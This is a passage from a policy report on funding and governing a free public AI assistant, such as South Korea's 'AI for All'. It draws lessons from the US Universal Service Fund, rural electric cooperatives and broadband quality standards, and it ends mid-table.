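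The complaint about fixed payments applies to only a small part of the budget. If the ministry keeps to its September plan, the equal grants are 30 billion won out of 250 billion, and the much larger sum for computing is already allocated according to use. Coupons would still give operators income instead of chips. A company could keep whatever it didn't spend on serving the coupon's holder, so it would gain by signing people up and then giving them as little computing as they would tolerate. Funding by use has the opposite fault, because it rewards excessive use.

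Charging people and then refunding them seems more likely to harm the scheme than help it. Its main competitors are the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the 21 million Koreans who use them do not seem to be put off by the lack of a charge, though price may influence how people judge a product. People who are unsure whether an assistant is worth an hour of their time are unlikely to pay in advance and apply for a refund, and those who most need help with forms would be the most likely to give up on claiming it.

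Lee also proposed a "data dividend". Wider use of a Korean assistant gives its developers more data to improve it, so he wants the people who contribute that data to share in the benefit. Bae suggested that users who share records of their activity could earn points, according to *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (김, 2026). Lee also proposed points, convertible into local currency, for people who use AI for All to study. He asked ministers to examine these ideas but did not set a rate, a budget or a starting date.

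The principle is reasonable, since users' conversations have commercial value and companies usually take them without paying. Lee also made a security argument, telling the cabinet that "our data should be managed by us, utilised by us". But a payment that rises with use would go mostly to people who already use AI heavily, and in the American and European surveys those people are younger, richer and better educated than the rest. That fits poorly with a policy meant to leave nobody behind. The payment would also encourage people to hold pointless conversations, or have software generate them, and text produced to collect points would be of little use for training a model.

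Privacy is a more serious problem. A few thousand won means more to a poor household than to a rich one, so the offer would draw the most personal data from the poorest people. A fairer version would pay a flat amount for a clearly described set of data, let people exclude any conversation, and give those who refuse the same assistant. The ministry could then increase use separately, by making the service good and teaching people what it can do.

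### Rules for answers on contested subjects

The ministry's publicised rules cover models, price, access and security. None of the rules described in press reports covers how an assistant should answer questions about elections, relations with North Korea or other disputed subjects. An unpublicised rule could still exist, because the bidding guide sets out the selection criteria in more detail and the agreements with the operators may contain further conditions. If there is one, residents should be able to read it before they start asking the assistants about politics.

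The safety work that officials have described mostly doesn't address political questions, such as how the assistant should describe the president's record. A red team is attacking the system to find vulnerabilities, and the government is setting up a team to collect the public's comments. In November the state agency that promotes the IT industry said it would strengthen safety measures against side effects from agents. An agent could, for example, send an application to the wrong office.

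On 1 December, Reform Party lawmaker Lee Jun-seok called for the lightest possible guardrails on political and social questions (송, 2026, *이준석 "모두의 AI, 정치·사회 질문에 '가드레일' 안돼...답변 제한 최소화해야*). Unless the ministry has set a common standard, the companies will set their own guardrails through the training of at least seven models and the system prompts of three services, knowing that the same ministry decides how much computing each company receives.

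## What do universal service funds show about who should pay?

South Korea pays for AI for All out of its annual budget. The United States instead supports universal telephone and internet service through a charge on telephone companies, which pass the cost on to their customers. The money goes into the Universal Service Fund, which spends about $8 billion a year. The fund's accounts show in detail what happens when one industry's customers pay for a public goal.

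The Communications Act of 1934 told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, to make communications available to all Americans at reasonable prices. For decades, regulators pursued this goal through the prices they approved. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), long-distance callers, businesses and urban customers paid more than their service cost so that local callers, households and rural customers could pay less. Such hidden subsidies work only under a monopoly, because a competitor can undercut the inflated prices and ignore the customers who are expensive to serve. When Congress opened the market to competition in 1996, it replaced the hidden subsidies with an explicit fund.

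### From the law to the phone bill

Section 254 of the amended Act requires every company that carries calls or data between states to contribute. The FCC spends the money on four programmes:

- High Cost pays companies to serve rural and other expensive areas at prices close to those in cities.
- E-Rate gives schools and libraries a discount on their connections.
- Rural Health Care does the same for rural hospitals and clinics.
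- Lifeline takes money off poor households' monthly bills, usually $9.25.

Most of the money therefore goes to companies and institutions. In the third quarter of 2026, High Cost made up 53 per cent of the projected spending and Lifeline 13 per cent, according to the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026).

The FCC sets the charge every three months as a percentage called the contribution factor. In principle, it is the money the fund needs divided by the revenue of the companies that pay. The fund's administrator, a non-profit called the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), estimates what the four programmes will cost, adds overheads and corrects for earlier quarters. For July to September 2026, the total was $2.003 billion, and the companies expected to collect $7.222 billion from interstate and international services.

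The FCC then subtracted the $2.003 billion from the revenue, because the surcharges that customers pay count as revenue and would otherwise be charged a second time. It also took off 1 per cent for contributions it would fail to collect. That left $5.167 billion, and dividing $2.003 billion by this amount gave a factor of 38.8 per cent, rounded up.

Companies may pass the cost on to their customers but may not mark it up. A customer with $10 of interstate charges could pay up to $3.88 more in that quarter. Rich and poor households pay the same rate, but people on low incomes usually spend a larger share of their money on the phone. Poor households that have not signed up for Lifeline also help pay for those that have.

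### Why the rate keeps rising

The Universal Service Fund's contribution factor rose from 29.0 per cent in the spring of 2023 (USAC, *Contribution Factors*) to 42.0 per cent this quarter (USAC announcement, September). It is due to reach 48.3 per cent in January, a record for the third quarter in a row (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*).

The fund's spending explains little of the rise during 2026. The table compares the third-quarter figures with those in the FCC's *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) and the revenue in USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026). The fourth-quarter need is an estimate calculated from the contribution factor.

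| Quarter of 2026 | Money needed | Reported revenue | Revenue after adjustments | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.061bn | $7.604bn | $5.488bn | 37.6% |
| Third | $2.003bn | $7.222bn | $5.167bn | 38.8% |
| Fourth | about $2.03bn | $6.910bn | about $4.83bn | 42.0% |

Between the first quarter and the third, the amount needed for the fund fell by 3 per cent, but the rate rose because the adjusted revenue it applies to fell by 6 per cent. If that revenue had held steady, the rate would have dropped to about 36.5 per cent. Revenue fell by about another 6 per cent in the fourth quarter. The amount needed has probably grown as well, because revenue would have to fall by about 13 per cent in three months to explain the jump in the rate planned for January on its own.

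The FCC also kept the summer rate down with a one-off use of $125 million in unspent school and library money, which reduced the amount the fund had to collect. Adding that sum back into the formula gives a rate of 42.3 per cent. Billy Jack Gregg, an analyst and former consumer advocate, had forecast the same rate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026).

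The underlying problem is that the fund pays for broadband with a charge on voice calls. As people move from calls to internet services, the revenue subject to the charge shrinks, and the remaining callers pay a higher rate. Gregg wants broadband providers to contribute. Other proposals would have Congress fund the programmes directly each year or extend the charge to large technology companies and social media platforms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Expected to Hit Record 39.3 Percent* (2025). A bipartisan group in Congress restarted work on reform in June 2025, when the contribution factor was 36.6 per cent.

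### What the Supreme Court decided

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress could not let an agency collect a tax without setting a rate or a maximum. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion applied the usual test, under which Congress may leave decisions to an agency if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

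The Court found that principle in the word "sufficient". Section 254 requires the FCC to collect contributions sufficient for its programmes, so it may collect neither less nor more than they need. This requirement limits the FCC only because the law also specifies who should benefit and which services qualify. The FCC may support a service only if it is affordable, it is essential to education, public health or public safety, and a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. The Court added that a numerical cap could be a weaker safeguard, since a law with a very high cap and no other conditions would leave an agency almost unconstrained.

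An AI assistant would probably fail the majority-subscription test, since few American households pay for one. The section also covers only telecommunications, so Congress would need to pass a new law to fund an assistant this way. In other countries too, if a government promises "AI for everyone" without saying what service it guarantees, nobody can tell how much money is enough, and a levy has no natural limit.

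The Court also approved the role of USAC, which an association of telephone companies owns, because the FCC can revise USAC's estimates and makes the final decision. But on 15 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) that Congress had never authorised the FCC to create USAC, and struck down the factor for the last quarter of 2025. *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC has asked all 17 judges of the court to rehear the case. The FCC warns that the ruling could disrupt the fund as soon as it takes effect, which is due in the week of 7 December. The $8 billion fund has operated for 28 years and is now at risk because of how the FCC set up USAC, so a government that wants a separate body to run an AI fund should create it by statute.

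### How many people would have paid anyway

A subsidy achieves most when it reaches people who would otherwise go without the service. Daniel Ackerberg, Michael Riordan and colleagues tested this for telephones in *Low-Income Demand for Local Telephone Service* by comparing places with different subsidised prices. They estimated that the share of low-income households with a telephone would have been 4.1 percentage points lower without Lifeline and Link-Up, a companion programme that cut the one-off connection cost.

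That gain is real but small compared with the number of households receiving help. If a third of low-income households were enrolled, for example, only about one subsidy in eight would have gone to a household that would otherwise have had no telephone. In a 2015 review of Lifeline, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also concluded that many recipients would probably subscribe without the subsidy. It criticised the FCC for never having evaluated the programme's effect.

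For a poor household that would have bought a phone anyway, a subsidy of $9.25 a month is useful income support, but a government could provide that in cash. Ackerberg and colleagues also found that Link-Up added more subscribers per dollar than Lifeline did. An assistant has no connection fee, but new users face a comparable hurdle in learning what to use it for. The telephone evidence therefore mildly supports Malta's decision to begin with a course, and gives less support to paying everyone's subscription year after year.

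### A grant that ran out and a fund that did not spend

Congress tried direct funding with the Affordable Connectivity Program. The infrastructure law of November 2021 gave it a one-time $14.2 billion to take up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, or up to $75 on tribal lands. By February 2024 about 23 million households had enrolled, more than one in six American households. The FCC then closed enrolment because the money was running out. April was the last month of full discounts, and the programme ended on 1 June after Congress failed to renew it.

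The Affordable Connectivity Program had a fixed sum to spend, so its money ran out sooner as more households joined. At $30 a month each, 23 million households cost about $8.3 billion a year, as much as the entire Universal Service Fund. Moving the programme into the fund would have given it a permanent source of money, but on the latest revenue figures the contribution factor would now be about 85 per cent.

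The evidence on what households lost is mixed. In an FCC survey of people in the programme, 68 per cent said they had previously had no internet service or only an inconsistent one. That figure combines people who had never been connected with people who sometimes missed a payment. Charter, the cable company with the most enrolled customers, had about five million of them. It lost about 260,000 internet customers in the two quarters after April 2024 and attributed most of the loss to the end of the programme. So most of its subsidised customers seem to have stayed at first, some on cheaper plans. The company's figures don't show what those customers gave up to pay the bill.

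India has had the opposite problem, collecting far more for rural service than it has spent. Since the early 2000s it has charged telephone companies 5 per cent of their adjusted revenue for this purpose, through a fund now called Digital Bharat Nidhi. The money goes into the government's general account, and the fund can spend only what parliament allocates to it. By 2024 the companies estimated the unspent balance at roughly 800 billion rupees, or nearly $10 billion, and were asking the government to suspend the charge until it had used the money.

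The American formula ties the charge to the fund's needs, so the fund can't build up such a surplus for long, but companies can't predict their rate. India's fixed rate is predictable but isn't tied to spending. An AI levy could combine the two if parliament fixed the rate for several years but had it fall automatically whenever the unspent balance exceeded, say, six months of costs.

### A levy on AI revenue

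Suppose a country of 50 million people in 20 million households uses such a levy to fund a public assistant, and 15 million people use it. If each user costs the state $12 a year, close to the South Korean budget per user, the levy must raise $180 million a year.

A levy on household subscriptions could not raise that. If 3 per cent of households pay $20 a month for an AI plan, roughly the American pattern, they spend $144 million a year, and the levy would have to be 125 per cent. It would have to cover business spending too. If businesses buy another $3 billion of AI services, the rate falls to 5.7 per cent, or about $1.15 a month on a $20 subscription. But if each user costs $100, still well below the retail price of a premium plan, the scheme would cost $1.5 billion and the rate would rise to 48 per cent.

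Customers would bear most of this cost, as telephone customers do. Businesses would account for most of the spending, and they would recover some of the cost through their own prices. Spending on AI is growing, so the levy would not start with a shrinking base like the telephone fund's, but its base could shrink later. A business that runs a freely available model on its own computers buys no AI service, and if a third of the business spending in the example moved that way, the rate would rise from 5.7 to 8.4 per cent. Companies also sell AI as part of other products, such as Microsoft 365 Personal, so somebody would have to decide how much of the price counts as AI. A country whose AI suppliers are mostly American might also face a trade dispute, since the United States has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services.

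A compulsory charge gives the companies no direct say over the assistant, because they can't withhold payment when they dislike an answer. They can still lobby over what counts as revenue, or sue. One party in the October case resells telephone services and pays into the fund. The risk of company influence is greater if the same companies pay the levy and run the public assistant, because they would then negotiate with one ministry over both.

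### The general budget and a household fee

If taxpayers paid the same $180 million, the cost would be $3.60 per resident. Where income tax provides much of the revenue, richer people would pay more of it, which suits a policy meant to help those with least. No new body would have to define AI revenue or collect a charge. At this scale, the general budget is the best option, because a levy would cause years of argument over a small sum.

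The weakness of yearly funding is that a parliament can stop paying. Malta has not promised a second year, and the American internet discount ended with 23 million households enrolled. A law that committed money for five years and required a year's notice before closure would reduce this risk, though a later parliament could repeal it. Yearly funding also gives ministers and legislators more power than any other funding method, because they can threaten a cut when an answer embarrasses them or attach conditions to the money. Congress made internet filters a condition of some discounts for schools and libraries, a rule the FCC is now reviewing in *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026).

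Several countries have funded public broadcasting with a fee on every household. In the example, such a fee would be $9 a year. Its income is very stable because the number of households barely changes, and the assistant doesn't have to compete for money in the yearly budget. But a poor household pays as much as a rich one unless the law exempts it. Sending 20 million small bills and pursuing those who don't pay could use up much of the money, so the fee makes sense only if it is added to an existing bill. It would also be hard to defend to the many people who say they don't need a chatbot. Paying would give individual households little power, although a fee that everyone sees may make the public more likely to complain about the service.

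### Advertising and payment in data

With advertising, the treasury would not have to pay, but advertisers would need to provide $12 per user in the example, and they would recover that through their prices. Their spending also drops in a recession, when more people need help with debts and benefits. Advertisers would also have influence that users would find hard to detect. Someone who asks a public assistant how to consolidate three loans needs an answer that no lender has paid to shape. An operator can keep advertisements separate from answers, but its income would still depend on advertisers' goodwill.

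Users' data could instead fund the service, if users let the operator train models on their conversations or sell what it learns from them. Unlike South Korea's proposed data dividend, this would give users no money, only the service, but it has the same fault of drawing the most data from people with the least money. The income would depend on developers' demand for such conversations, which could change quickly as their training methods change. The buyers would have power over what the operator records and how long it keeps those records. Users who understood the arrangement would have good reason to avoid questions about an illness or an unpaid tax bill, which are among those a free assistant is most useful for.

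## What do rural electricity cooperatives show about ownership?

The Universal Service Fund pays companies to serve customers they would otherwise avoid. To bring electricity to farms, the US government instead lent farmers money to build and own the power lines themselves. The cooperatives they formed were very good at getting lines built but much worse at giving members control.

### Why utilities avoided farms

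By 1930 about 85 per cent of non-farm homes in the United States had electricity, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of farms. The main obstacle was distance. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country, according to a 1925 trade publication quoted in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). A project overseen by a utilities' association built lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

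Utilities also expected farmers to use little power. In an experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928, eight farms used 50 per cent more power than the organisers had predicted. But the farms had free use of electrical appliances and machines, which most farmers would have had to buy.

### Loans to members

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935. It offered 25-year loans at about 3 per cent interest, roughly half the usual rate for such projects (Kitchens and Fishback, *Flip the Switch*, 2013). A typical borrower needed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers. The borrower repaid about $1.36 per customer a month, collected through electricity bills.

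Private utilities could apply too, but many thought the REA's limits on prices would make the lines unprofitable. About 90 per cent of the money went to cooperatives, non-profit companies that their customers own. A farmer paid $5 to join and had one vote in elections for the board, however large the farm. Any surplus belonged to the members, although the board decided when to pay it out.

The utilities resisted, sending people to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about what members would owe if the cooperative went bankrupt. The true answer was $5, but the fear delayed some cooperatives and prevented others. Many farmers were already wary because dairies and other farm cooperatives had failed in the 1920s.

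To help the new cooperatives, the REA wrote a model law for states to adopt, trained managers and bookkeepers, and drew up standard contracts for buying power. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles and simplified the equipment, which cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850.

At first the REA favoured places near existing power lines and wanted at least three customers per mile. The Pedernales cooperative in Texas had fewer than two, and got its loan only because Lyndon Johnson, then a young congressman, lobbied Roosevelt for an exception. In the 1940s the REA adopted a policy called area coverage, which required each cooperative to plan service for its whole territory. Customers on busy roads then helped pay for lines to isolated farms.

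By 1940, lines built with REA loans had connected more than 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number that had electricity in 1935. In Minnesota, the share of farms with power rose from 30 per cent in 1940 to 79.7 per cent in 1945, according to MinnPost (2017). The national share passed 90 per cent by 1950.

### What electricity did for American farms

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 rural counties over the 1930s by how much REA money each received per farm. They adjusted for other federal spending, conditions before the loans and distance from the grid. They found no sign that the counties that later got more money had already been doing better in the 1920s.

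The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, raised the value of a farm's output by about 5.4 per cent. Output per farm in counties that received loans still fell 5 per cent during the Depression, so without the loans it would have fallen about twice as far. The loans also accounted for around 13 per cent of the fall in infant mortality. They had little effect on shops and factories.

All this cost taxpayers little. If the cooperatives could otherwise have borrowed at 5 per cent, the low rate was worth about 19 per cent of the loan to them. But the government itself borrowed at similarly low rates, and almost every cooperative repaid. At the end of 1942 only 0.7 per cent of borrowers were behind on the principal.

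Lewis and Severnini studied a longer period. More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and their owners chose sites to suit city demand and construction costs. Some rural counties therefore got electricity earlier mainly because a plant happened to open nearby. Lewis and Severnini estimated from the rise in land values that the average rural household would have given up 24 per cent of its annual income to have electricity. The benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even where there were fewer than four farms per mile. About 60 per cent of the gain came from better living conditions at home, where pumped water and washing machines saved hours of work. By 2000 the counties that got power early had 15 per cent more people than similar counties that got it late.

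Neither study compares cooperatives with private companies serving the same kind of area. Both are good evidence that farm electricity was worth paying for and that lending was a cheap way to fund it. The cooperatives' contribution was to take the loans when most utilities would not.

### Why Kenya's results were different

An experiment in Kenya suggests that the benefits of a useful technology may not justify the cost of providing it to everyone. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) worked with Kenya's rural electrification agency in 150 communities that already had a transformer. They selected 2,289 unconnected households and randomly varied the connection price between communities. Households offered a discount had eight weeks to accept it.

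| Price of a connection | Share of households that took it |
|---|---|
| Free | nearly all |
| $171 | 24% |
| $284 | 7% |
| $398 (the normal price) | 1% |

Lee and colleagues estimated from these choices that a connection was worth $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost $739 even when everyone in a community joined, which spreads the cost of the poles and wires most widely. The newly connected households used very little electricity. About 16 and 32 months later, they were no better off than other households in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores, although they reported somewhat higher life satisfaction.

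Money explains part of the gap with the United States. When the researchers asked about a hypothetical price of $171, 58 per cent of households said they would pay it, but only 27 per cent said they would if they had to find the money in six weeks. American families could borrow through federal programmes to buy appliances, whereas many Kenyan families could afford little beyond lighting. The Kenyan service was also poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for a connection, and 29 of the 150 transformers had long blackouts, averaging four months. Lee and colleagues calculate that the benefits would slightly exceed the costs with steady income growth, available credit, reliable power and no overcharging by contractors.

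Waiting longer may not be enough. Masselus and colleagues (2024) returned to 41 Rwandan communities up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and electricity consumption had not grown.

The methods also differ. The American estimate of 24 per cent of income comes from land prices over three decades, while the Kenyan one comes from what poor households would pay within eight weeks, so the true gap is probably smaller than it appears. The REA also lent mostly to groups of farmers who had already organised and could show that they would pay their bills, whereas the researchers in Kenya made offers to households at random, including many that had no use for much power.

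The Kenyan result is a reason to distrust sign-up figures for a public assistant. Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but most then barely used it. Just as households need appliances to make use of electricity, people need a device, some confidence in using the assistant and a task worth bringing to it.

### Who controlled the cooperatives

Members have had formal control of their cooperatives from the start, but few of them vote. *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), a group that favours local ownership, reports that more than 70 per cent of electric cooperatives had turnouts below 10 per cent in board elections. Turnout in American municipal elections is about 21 per cent, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *How Democratic is Your Cooperative*. Turnout is still as low as 10 per cent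 at some Michigan cooperatives, Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports, though candidates there hope that worries about data centres and reliability will bring out more voters.

Boards tend to take low turnout as a sign that members are content. Leaders of Connexus Energy in Minnesota did so in 2019, when fewer than one member in ten voted, according to MPR News' *Connexus Energy board challengers lose election with low voter turnout* (2019). They may have been partly right, since the chair of Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii says turnout rises when prices are high or an issue is contentious. But the manager of the Delta cooperative in Mississippi also cited contentment to explain an all-white board that had routinely reappointed itself without an election, in an area where about 40 per cent of people were Black.

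*A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996) describes how white landowners came to run many Southern cooperatives. Boards collected proxies, forms that let someone else cast a member's vote, and sometimes offered cash prizes for them. Some cooperatives charged households more than twice as much per unit of electricity as large farms paid for irrigation. Many Black customers didn't know that they were members. In 1984 only 2 per cent of board members in twelve Southern states were Black, in areas where about 24 per cent of the population was Black (Pace, 1984, *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated*).

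In 1983 civil rights organisers tried to change this by backing challengers in board elections at 21 cooperatives. They won at one, Dixie Electric in Louisiana, where bills later fell. At Delta, the board walked out when the challengers' supporters arrived, then re-elected itself two months later. Progress since then has been slow. A study of 313 Southern cooperatives found that 4.4 per cent of directors were Black and 90.3 per cent were men, according to The Rural Blog (2016).

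Election rules explain much of why boards stay in power. *Grassroots Democracies?*, a draft book chapter on public and cooperative power, describes the 2021 election at Rappahannock Electric in Virginia. One candidate won 3,613 votes from members, more than twice as many as the runner-up. The board then gave the 6,049 proxy votes it held to the third-place candidate, who took the seat. Black Warrior Electric in Alabama held no board election for more than 60 years, because too few members came to its annual meetings to make a vote valid.

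Reform has usually needed pressure from outside. At Pedernales, a committee chosen by the board decided who could stand for election, and the general manager was paid $1.4 million in 2007. Members began protesting early that year, but every director up for re-election that summer won. The leadership gave way only after newspaper reports, lawsuits, a criminal investigation and the threat of new state laws. At Black Warrior, members sued, and in 2017 the board allowed postal voting. About 3,000 members voted by post and 100 in person, electing three new directors.

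Many cooperatives had no regulator to step in when elections failed. By 1940, 23 states had passed the REA's model law, which exempted cooperatives from state regulation on the grounds that members would regulate them. The REA insisted on sound finances and got them by checking accounts, approving managers and refusing loans to projects with high power costs. But it left democracy to the members and did little about rigged elections, so cooperatives were often undemocratic.

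Some cooperatives do much better. Kauai's cooperative lets members vote by phone, online or by post, and has an outside agency count the ballots. Its turnout averaged 31 per cent from 2006 to 2011. After decades of local organising, most directors of Roanoke Electric in North Carolina are Black, like most of its customers. But easier voting doesn't guarantee contested elections. When Roanoke introduced online voting, turnout reached about 10 per cent, and no one stood against the sitting directors.

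### Lines last for decades and models do not

A power line is expensive to build, cheap to maintain and useful for decades, so it suits a long loan. A cooperative that ran an assistant would have to pay for computing with every answer, and its chips and models would soon be out of date. If the members of a typical REA project had needed to repay their loan in five years instead of 25, the monthly cost per customer would have been $5.17 instead of $1.36. A low interest rate also helps less with a short loan. Borrowing at 3 per cent instead of 5 cuts the payments on a 25-year loan by 19 per cent, but on a five-year loan by only 5 per cent. An AI cooperative would therefore need regular income much more than it would need a lender like the REA.

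It would also need to be large. Roanoke has about 12,000 members. At $12 each per year, close to the South Korean budget per user, a cooperative of that size would have $144,000, which might pay for one good engineer.

Electric cooperatives solved a similar problem by joining together to own power plants or buy electricity in bulk. Wholesale power made up about 75 per cent of the early cooperatives' payments, so their survival could depend on the price they negotiated. But joint buying can take decisions away from members. NineStar Connect in Indiana must buy 95 per cent of its power from one such group until 2060, even if it finds a cheaper or cleaner source. A contract that long would serve an AI cooperative badly, because a model can fall behind within months. AI cooperatives could share the cost of computing and legal advice while keeping the right to change models at short notice.

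Unlike a household served by one set of power lines, anyone unhappy with a cooperative's AI assistant can switch to ChatGPT. A bad board would lose users, which limits how much it could overcharge them. But easy switching also weakens elections, because leaving is easier than campaigning for a seat on the board. Ownership would matter most for problems that users can't easily see or avoid by leaving, such as how the cooperative handles their stored conversations.

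### Non-profit operators today

The Public AI Inference Utility is the closest existing project to an electricity cooperative for AI. Inference is the computing a model does when it answers. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electric utility. The service has a chat website, whose code is public, where people can use models from public institutions, including Switzerland's Apertus and models from AI Singapore. Developers can also reach the models through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

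The project is a non-profit that raises money from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, according to Public AI's *About us*. It also relies on computing donated by companies and public bodies. It had more than 15,000 users in its first week in September 2025. By June 2026 it had thousands of users a day, according to AWS (2026), the Amazon cloud business that supplies some of its computing. South Korea's three operators hope for a combined 15 million users a month.

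Donated computing is a good way to start a service but a weak basis for an entitlement, because donors can stop giving when demand grows or their priorities change. Public AI also depends on commercial suppliers. It runs Apertus on machines it doesn't own in Amazon's Zurich data centres, and its system includes Bedrock Guardrails, an Amazon product that filters a model's inputs and outputs. Publishing the website's code lets outsiders inspect part of the service, but not everything that affects an answer.

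The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, goes further and trains its own models, called OLMo, with open data and code. It relies on Google and Nvidia for computing and is not under public control, as Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out. Neither organisation is a cooperative, so using their models doesn't give anyone a vote.

An established cooperative might be a better place to try member ownership than a new one. Roanoke already runs a broadband service on a network it first built to manage electricity demand, and NineStar has added water and sewage services. Both know their members and have billing systems, staff and elections. They could buy members access to an assistant without training a model or owning a data centre.

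### What members could decide

Members could sensibly vote on the few choices that affect everyone: the monthly fee, how much use it covers, and whether the cooperative may store conversations or let a developer train on them. They could also choose between suppliers after trying each one. The elected board would handle contracts and staff, and could set the assistant's languages and tone through the system prompt. Members would have much less say over the behavior a model learned in training. They could pay to train an openly available model further, but a small cooperative could afford very little of this.

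A government that funds such a cooperative should set conditions on its elections as well as its accounts. It could ban proxies that the board controls, require postal and online voting, and let candidates get on the ballot with a modest number of signatures. It should also let an outside regulator order an election when the board fails to hold one, so that members don't have to go to court, as Black Warrior's members did to get their first election in more than 60 years.

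## How good must the guaranteed assistant be?

A government could keep a promise of "AI for everyone" with a cheap model that writes pleasant birthday messages but gets tax questions wrong. To prevent that, the entitlement needs a quality floor, a guaranteed minimum standard of service. American regulators have set such floors for internet service since the 1990s, but most of the floors fell behind the service people were using.

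### Three ways to set a floor

A fixed standard is easy to check and to budget for, but it becomes outdated. In 1999 the FCC defined advanced broadband as 200 kilobits per second in each direction, and it kept that definition for eleven years. By 2009 the median American home connection delivered about 3 megabits per second, 15 times as much.

A regulator can instead revise the standard as services improve. The FCC has to report regularly on whether broadband is reaching all Americans, which gives it many chances to update its definition. It has raised the minimum download speed three times, to 4 megabits per second in 2010, 25 in 2015 and 100 in 2024. The 25-megabit definition lasted nine years, and by the end the median fixed connection in Ookla's speed tests was above 200. Regulators have a reason to delay, because a higher standard makes their record look worse. After the 2015 change,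 55 million Americans counted as having no access to broadband.

The third method ties the floor to what most people buy, as the majority-subscription test in section 254 does. This protects the public from paying for a fad but guarantees a delay. Pew found that about half of American adults had broadband at home in 2007, but Lifeline, the discount for poor households, did not cover it until December 2016. Part of the delay had a legal cause, since the FCC did not classify broadband as telecommunications until 2015.

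When the FCC added broadband to Lifeline, it wrote a formula to keep the minimum service up to date. From 2019, the mobile data allowance was supposed to equal 70 per cent of what the average household used, but the FCC overrode the formula every time.

| From December | Allowance under the formula | Allowance the FCC required |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.75 GB a month | 3 GB |
| 2020 | 11.75 GB | 4.5 GB |
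| 2021 | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |

The FCC then extended the freeze year after year. The formula tracked use well, but the discount was not tied to it and stayed at $9.25 a month. Phone companies had objected that they would therefore have to start charging poor customers for the larger allowance.

### Applying them to AI

A fixed standard would age much faster for AI than it did for broadband. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from several tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, equalled the company's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A government that had guaranteed September's best quality could have met its promise cheaply by November, but better models were already available by then.

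A regulator revising the standard would also have to account for changes in the tests. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra ranked below a Meta model on the Intelligence Index. The next day Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, and GPT-6 Astra rose to second place, according to 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. George Cameron, the company's co-founder, told 장 that the index has to keep changing because models' abilities do, and the company keeps some questions private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. If a law required "a score of 50", the standard it set would change whenever the testers updated their questions. A safer law would require a result relative to other assistants, measured on the same questions in the same week.

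Most chatbot users choose a free version, so a standard tied to the market would be the quality of free ChatGPT or Gemini. That standard would rise without officials having to act, but it would also fall if companies cut back their free versions. A sensible rule would require the public assistant to match the popular free services on the tasks residents bring to it, and never to get worse from year to year. An independent tester could check this every six months. If the tester raised the standard, the budget would have to rise too, or the standard would end up like Lifeline's.

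### "90 per cent as good"

None of the South Korean science ministry's publicised rules sets a floor of this kind. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, told bidders in July that the performance users notice matters more than benchmark scores. He added that people would not use a poor service, and that the ministry might replace an operator with very few users (안, 2026, *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯*). But user numbers are a weak check on quality, because Kakao can reach nearly everyone in the country with its assistant, and users of weaker models in Anthropic's negotiation study did not notice that they were getting worse deals.

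On 1 December Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet that AI for All had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. 김 reports his figure as 90 per cent or more, and AsiaOne reports it as almost 90. None of these reports explains how the performance was measured, which foreign service was the comparison or which of the three Korean services he meant. A week earlier, after trying AI for All, Bae had said only that it could compete with American services "to some extent", according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다"*.

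The ministry originally aimed to match free foreign services, but Bae now aims higher. He argues, with good reason, that people would gain nothing from another chatbot of the same quality.

The best independent evidence is a test the ministry commissioned from Artificial Analysis in August, which covered four Korean models. The table compares the Korean scores from 서's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026) with two foreign models' scores from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published three weeks later, just before the September overhaul.

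| Korean model | Index score | As a share of GPT-6 Astra (61) | As a share of Claude Fable 5.1 (66) |
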